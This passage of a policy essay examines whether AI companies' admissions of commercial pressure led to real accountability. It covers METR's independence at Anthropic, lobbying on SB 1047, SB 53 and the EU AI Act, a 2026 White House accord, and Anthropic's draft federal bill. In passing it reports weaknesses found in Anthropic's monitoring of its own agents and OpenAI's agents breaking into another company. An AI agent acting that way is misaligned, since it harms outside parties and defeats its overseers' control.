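The Enron case supports the critics less well. The law required Enron to have an independent auditor, so a legal requirement alone didn't prevent the failure. Enron chose Arthur Andersen and paid it $52 million in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing. METR receives nothing comparable from Anthropic. However, the regulator of America's national banks gets nearly all its budget from fees that the banks must pay, and few people conclude that the regulator works for the banks. Money from a company most threatens an auditor's independence when the company can threaten to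 withhold it. The same is true of access and tokens.

Regulators also don't always use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had seen much of the problem but hadn't forced the bank to fix it.

METR has one advantage over these supervisors, who normally have to keep their findings about a particular bank secret. Supervisors can be effective in secret because they can act on what they find. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so it depends on telling people who might. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's November report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. A redaction therefore does more harm to METR's work than it would to a bank examiner's.

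### Do unwelcome findings prove independence?

METR's defenders can answer that it has repeatedly criticised its host, Anthropic. In March 2026 it reported several new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another of the company's risk reports and wrote that "we do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". It criticised the company for relying on a staff survey that was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic responded by giving METR more access.

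This is good evidence that METR will publish criticism, but weaker evidence that Anthropic would never expel METR. A company with a one-in-five chance of expelling its evaluators after each critical report would still keep them through two such reports 64% of the time. Even if the company never carried out the threat, evaluators could soften some sentences to protect their access, and nobody outside would see the original wording.

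The findings may also have been only mildly unwelcome to Anthropic. Amodei had named the acceleration of AI research as his first concern two months before METR measured it, and some investors would be pleased that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast. The criticism of the August report was more uncomfortable, but it did not require the company to withdraw a product. A finding that Anthropic should delay a profitable model, published while a competitor was about to release one, would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

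### Describing an incentive and giving someone access

The outsiders in these cases differ in what they can see, what they can publish and how easily the company can get rid of them.

| Who is checking | Access | Freedom to publish | Protection from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critics whom Olah invited at the Vatican | None beyond what is public | Complete | They have no access to lose |
| A safety employee | Whatever the job allows | Limited by confidentiality rules | Some, if the employee reports to the right authority |
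| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No company veto, but redactions | Only the embarrassment that removing it would cause |
| A federal bank supervisor | A legal right to records | Very little | Set by law |

An admission that only describes incentives gives outsiders no new access to a company. Amodei's essay went further by tying its admission to access for outsiders and suggesting one by name. Within two months, METR could tell the public that a specific sentence in an Anthropic report was misleading. None of the purely verbal admissions of 2026 had produced a comparable result.

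But the admission may not be why inspectors got access. METR was already working inside Anthropic when Amodei wrote the essay. Google and Meta also joined the pilot study, and OpenAI invited METR in after its own agents had broken into another company. Incidents, an existing relationship and the prospect of regulation could explain most of this access, even without any executive mentioning commercial pressure. The admission perhaps made the commitment harder to abandon, since a company that has publicly blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom would look bad if it then expelled the people checking on it.

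Anthropic could offer stronger protection by contract. For example, it could guarantee METR's access for two years and agree to end it early only with a published reason and the consent of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. METR and Anthropic could also appoint a third party, such as a retired judge with technical advisers, to decide whether each disputed redaction fits the agreed categories. Anthropic would still control some of the terms, but it could no longer end METR's access early or impose a disputed redaction entirely by itself.

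## Whether admissions lead to binding rules

Even a firm contract with METR would bind only Anthropic. Insiders such as Hassabis blame competition for the pressure on every lab. If they are right, only a rule that also binds competitors would relieve that pressure. Several insiders have asked governments for such rules. Their requests are easier to judge than most admissions because readers can compare them with the text of bills and with the letters and drafts that companies often leave behind when they try to change a bill.

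### Altman asks for licences

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. When senators asked which models should need a licence, he mentioned those that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents.

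A month later, Billy Perrigo of TIME reported on documents OpenAI had sent to European officials in 2022, while the EU was drafting its AI Act. In them, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was not in itself a high-risk system. The version of the Act the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. OpenAI said officials had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's aims. About a week after his testimony, Altman had said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

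The two positions are less contradictory than they look, because OpenAI lobbied in Europe eight months before the testimony and GPT-3 was much weaker than the models Altman wanted to license. But both positions would have spared the products OpenAI was already selling. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 did impose duties on makers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for makers of the most powerful ones.

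The senators who led the American hearing, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a plan for AI legislation in September 2023 that included licences and an independent body to issue them. Congress never passed it. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He had earlier proposed something similar himself, which no legislature had yet adopted.

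### Two California bills

California came closer to a binding rule in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year.

OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should make such rules. Wiener replied that he was only asking large labs to keep their promise to test their models for catastrophic risks. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. It wanted the state to penalise developers mainly after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety rules before any harm, and it objected to a planned new regulator. Legislators accepted much of this. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits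 "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also backed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out expensive models regardless of how people used them.

Anthropic had a reasonable argument, because nobody knew which safety practices worked well enough to write into law. But its changes fit poorly with what its leaders have since admitted. If commercial pressure biases a company's judgement before a release, the same bias may lead it to think a penalty is unlikely, and a penalty imposed after a disaster comes too late for the victims.

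In 2025 Wiener tried again with SB 53, which drew on an expert report that Newsom had commissioned. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire auditors. In August OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a federal agreement. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, a few days before the final vote, and Newsom signed it later that month.

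In June 2026 Amodei said Anthropic had concentrated on transparency laws like this one because most policymakers and companies had wanted little or no regulation, and because stronger rules were hard to design before AI's most serious effects had appeared. He now considered such laws "not enough".

### What happened to voluntary promises

While these bills were going through, the companies were loosening some of their own rules. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give research on controlling superintelligent AI a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. It dissolved the team doing this research less than a year later, and former staff told Fortune that the team never received close to that share. OpenAI's first policy on dangerous capabilities, from December 2023, ruled out releasing a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. An April 2025 revision let the company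 relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection.

Anthropic followed the same logic in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to stop on its own if it could not control the risks. TIME reported that the company kept a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Those leaders decide whether both conditions hold, and they have the conflict of interest that Olah described.

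A company that weakens its own promise while asking for a law may sincerely believe that restraint is useless unless its rivals are restrained too, or it may be asking because the request makes the weaker promise look better. It would say much the same things in public either way, but a sincere company should want a law at least as strict as the promise it gave up.

### The employees' letter and the White House accord

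On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They were requesting the means to slow AI down, but did not propose a limit on the pace of development or say who should set one.

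Amodei took up their phrase in September and linked to the letter. He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted evaluators to work inside the labs, and companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He wrote that some of this would need government support because it is "legally challenging" for the companies to coordinate.

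The Trump administration preferred voluntary measures. In June, the president signed an order creating a voluntary review of advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that sets out four layers of checks on the companies, including evaluation by outsiders and independent supervision by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". At the same event, the vice president advocated working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White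 House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on a schedule. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reported that each company must set up an internal team to monitor its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) added that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. Faisal noted that companies face no penalty for missing the dates.

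Insiders had said that competition prevents the labs from restraining themselves, and the government responded by asking them to restrain themselves together. That could still help, because if all six hire auditors, none loses ground to the others by doing so. But a company that starts to fall behind could choose a lenient auditor or ignore an inconvenient finding, and nothing in the accord would stop it. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

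### Three versions of what Anthropic wants

Anthropic's proposals for a federal law changed twice in less than six months. When Amodei published the first version in June, he said testing for the most serious dangers should be mandatory, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said any override of state laws should be "surgical".

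In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Amodei (2026) presented the third version on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for legislation.

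| | June framework | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | No financial ties to the developer, with a system for rating and assigning them | Certify themselves, and the developer may pay them | Government agencies, or organisations that they license |
| Power to block a model | The government could block risky models | The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent | The government could block training, internal use or release, through a defined procedure |
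| State laws | Congress should override them only with a law at least as strict | Overrides state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 | States could go further than federal law in most areas |

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the June system for assigning evaluators as a defence against "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient evaluator. Four months later, Anthropic's own draft bill had no such defence. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) quoted the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

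The draft also made it hard to stop a model. The danger had to be imminent and about as great as a catastrophe under SB 53. The court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. He was "viscerally angry" about the draft, and thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

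Hashim did find some improvements on the leading bill in Congress, including better rules on company security and on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic also had a reason to want judges involved. The Trump administration had already clashed with the company, and an official with unrestricted power to block models could use that power against a political opponent. Still, a bill could let judges review such decisions without making them ignore the government's experts.

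Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded within days that the draft was a translation of the June ideas for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, not everything it would ideally want. But he took this draft as a sign that Anthropic was fairly comfortable with a compromise he considered unacceptable. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Six weeks later, Amodei's essay took a much stronger position on all three subjects in the table.

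The November essay proposes requiring companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. It also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a company can use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version itself and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

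These delays may gain much less time than Amodei hoped for in September. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the 60-day wait into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. The wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers could keep using the best AI already in use, which was only slightly worse. The 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calculated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up research, but both analyses estimate that the proposed wait would gain much less than the year or two Amodei wanted.

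Investors also showed no sign of expecting the delays to be expensive. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, though shares move for many reasons and Anthropic's had recently dipped below their offering price.

### The states and Congress

Binding rules have so far come mostly from US states and the EU. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original text banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's law before signing it that December. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version while asking for a federal law. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety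 incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Such audits were also one of the main provisions of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed.

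Congress has passed nothing comparable. By early December its members had made three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- The FRONTIER Act, in a revised version by Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
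- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is close to the licence Altman proposed in 2023 and rejected in 2025.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

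### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is normal, and that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors away. On this view, an executive who calls for regulation may be asking for protection from competitors.

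Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI. Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks had also called Amodei's latest plan regulatory capture. Karpf, from the opposite political side, argued that Amodei's September proposals would all benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would make competitors do testing that Anthropic already does. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

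Of these critics, Sacks uses the charge to oppose new rules, while Karpf and Noah want rules that the industry does not write. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. That would not require Congress to pass a law that the industry had helped to draft.

Anthropic's proposals would bind Anthropic too, as its defenders can point out, but a rule that binds everyone can still favour the company that proposed it. Suppose that testing and reports cost every developer $50 million a year. That would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, at the rate it was earning in the third quarter of 2026, but more than 8% for a developer with revenue of $600 million. A threshold like New York's protects start-ups, but the companies just above it would still find the rule much harder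 to afford than Anthropic would.

Compulsory testing and embedded evaluators therefore fit the charge best, since Anthropic already pays for much of this work. The November essay proposes letting government agencies write the standards or license others to do the testing, which would limit Anthropic's advantage. But The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) questions whether officials understand these models any better than the developers, who admit to understanding very little. An agency without enough experts would have to borrow them from the labs, and might adopt the labs' standards even if no lobbyist had influenced the law.

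The waiting period doesn't fit the charge well. It restricts the use of strong models in research, so a company that relies heavily on AI to build AI would lose more time than one that doesn't. METR's November assessment suggests that Anthropic does rely heavily on AI for this. A legal wait would also be at least four times as long as the one Anthropic chose for itself.

A government power to stop training or release would also threaten Anthropic, because the most capable models are the most likely to alarm officials. Lifland expects such decisions to be hard and contested, given the state of the science, but considers the power "better than trusting the companies to accurately weigh the risks". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei opposing weaker liability for harm and arguing that a company should remain liable even if it has complied with AI legislation.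 A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would have asked for weaker liability and for compliance to count as a defense.

So the charge is weak against much of the November essay and stronger against the October draft. But the draft would have helped Anthropic mainly by limiting what the government could do to any frontier lab, and only secondarily by burdening its rivals. The draft may be better evidence of what Anthropic would settle for, because it was written for lawmakers and the essay was written for the public. Outsiders will learn more when Congress begins to negotiate and they can compare the amendments Anthropic requests with what Amodei wrote.

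### Did the admissions change anything?

Several of these rules predate the 2026 admissions, so the admissions cannot have caused them. California and New York signed their laws in 2025. Hashim notes that the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act floated a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill in July, so Amodei's September essay cannot have prompted it.

It is unclear whether that essay influenced the accord, which came about two weeks later and shares the essay's idea of outside evaluators. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming series of AI safety failures, and Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one of his two reasons for writing. The attack could therefore have led to both the essay and the accord, even if neither influenced the other.

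Elections may matter more than either. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Voters unhappy about AI had helped put the subject on the agenda. By contrast, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's proposals.

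A few documents connect insiders' words to lawmakers' actions. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licences less than four months after Altman recommended them at their hearing. Wiener defended SB 1047 by pointing to the labs' promises to test their models. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the risks in Anthropic's prospectus when she questioned the company in October. In each case the lawmaker used something fairly specific, such as a proposed agency, a promise or a signed list of risks. None of these cases shows that a legislator changed a vote or a clause because an executive had admitted to commercial pressure.

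Outside critics had a more visible effect. Within days of the leak, their objections to particular clauses led Anthropic to promise a revision. They could make these objections because Politico had obtained the text. Without it, they would have had only the June framework, which was stricter, and Anthropic's public statements in favour of regulation.

Stronger evidence that an admission mattered could come from a bill's opening findings, where legislators explain why they are acting, or from a sponsor who says which statement changed their mind. Comparing drafts from before and after a speech would also help, especially if the later draft shared an unusual detail with the speech. A requirement for independent audits would be weak evidence of Amodei's influence, because people had proposed them for years before he did. A 60-to-90-day waiting period in a bill next year would be much harder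 to explain without his essay. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth resemble the limits on the rate of progress that Amodei called for in September, so that draft is a good place to look for his influence.

The table scores five of these cases on the elements of Bovens's definition of accountability, according to what each has done or would require.

| Case | Explanation | Questioning | Judgement | Consequences |
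|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, 2023 | Partly: risks in general, few past decisions | Yes: senators, under oath | No | No |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | No: a request to government | No | No | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Partly: to auditors and boards | Partly: by auditors the companies hire | Partly: audits and board reviews | No penalties |
| Anthropic's leaked draft, October 2026 | Partly: a public defence by its head of federal affairs | Partly: critics could ask but not compel | Yes: by critics and the press | Partly: embarrassment and a promised revision |
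| New York and Illinois laws, from 2027 | Yes: published frameworks and incident reports | Partly: outside audits in Illinois from 2028 | Yes: by state authorities and courts | Yes: fines, though small for the largest labs |
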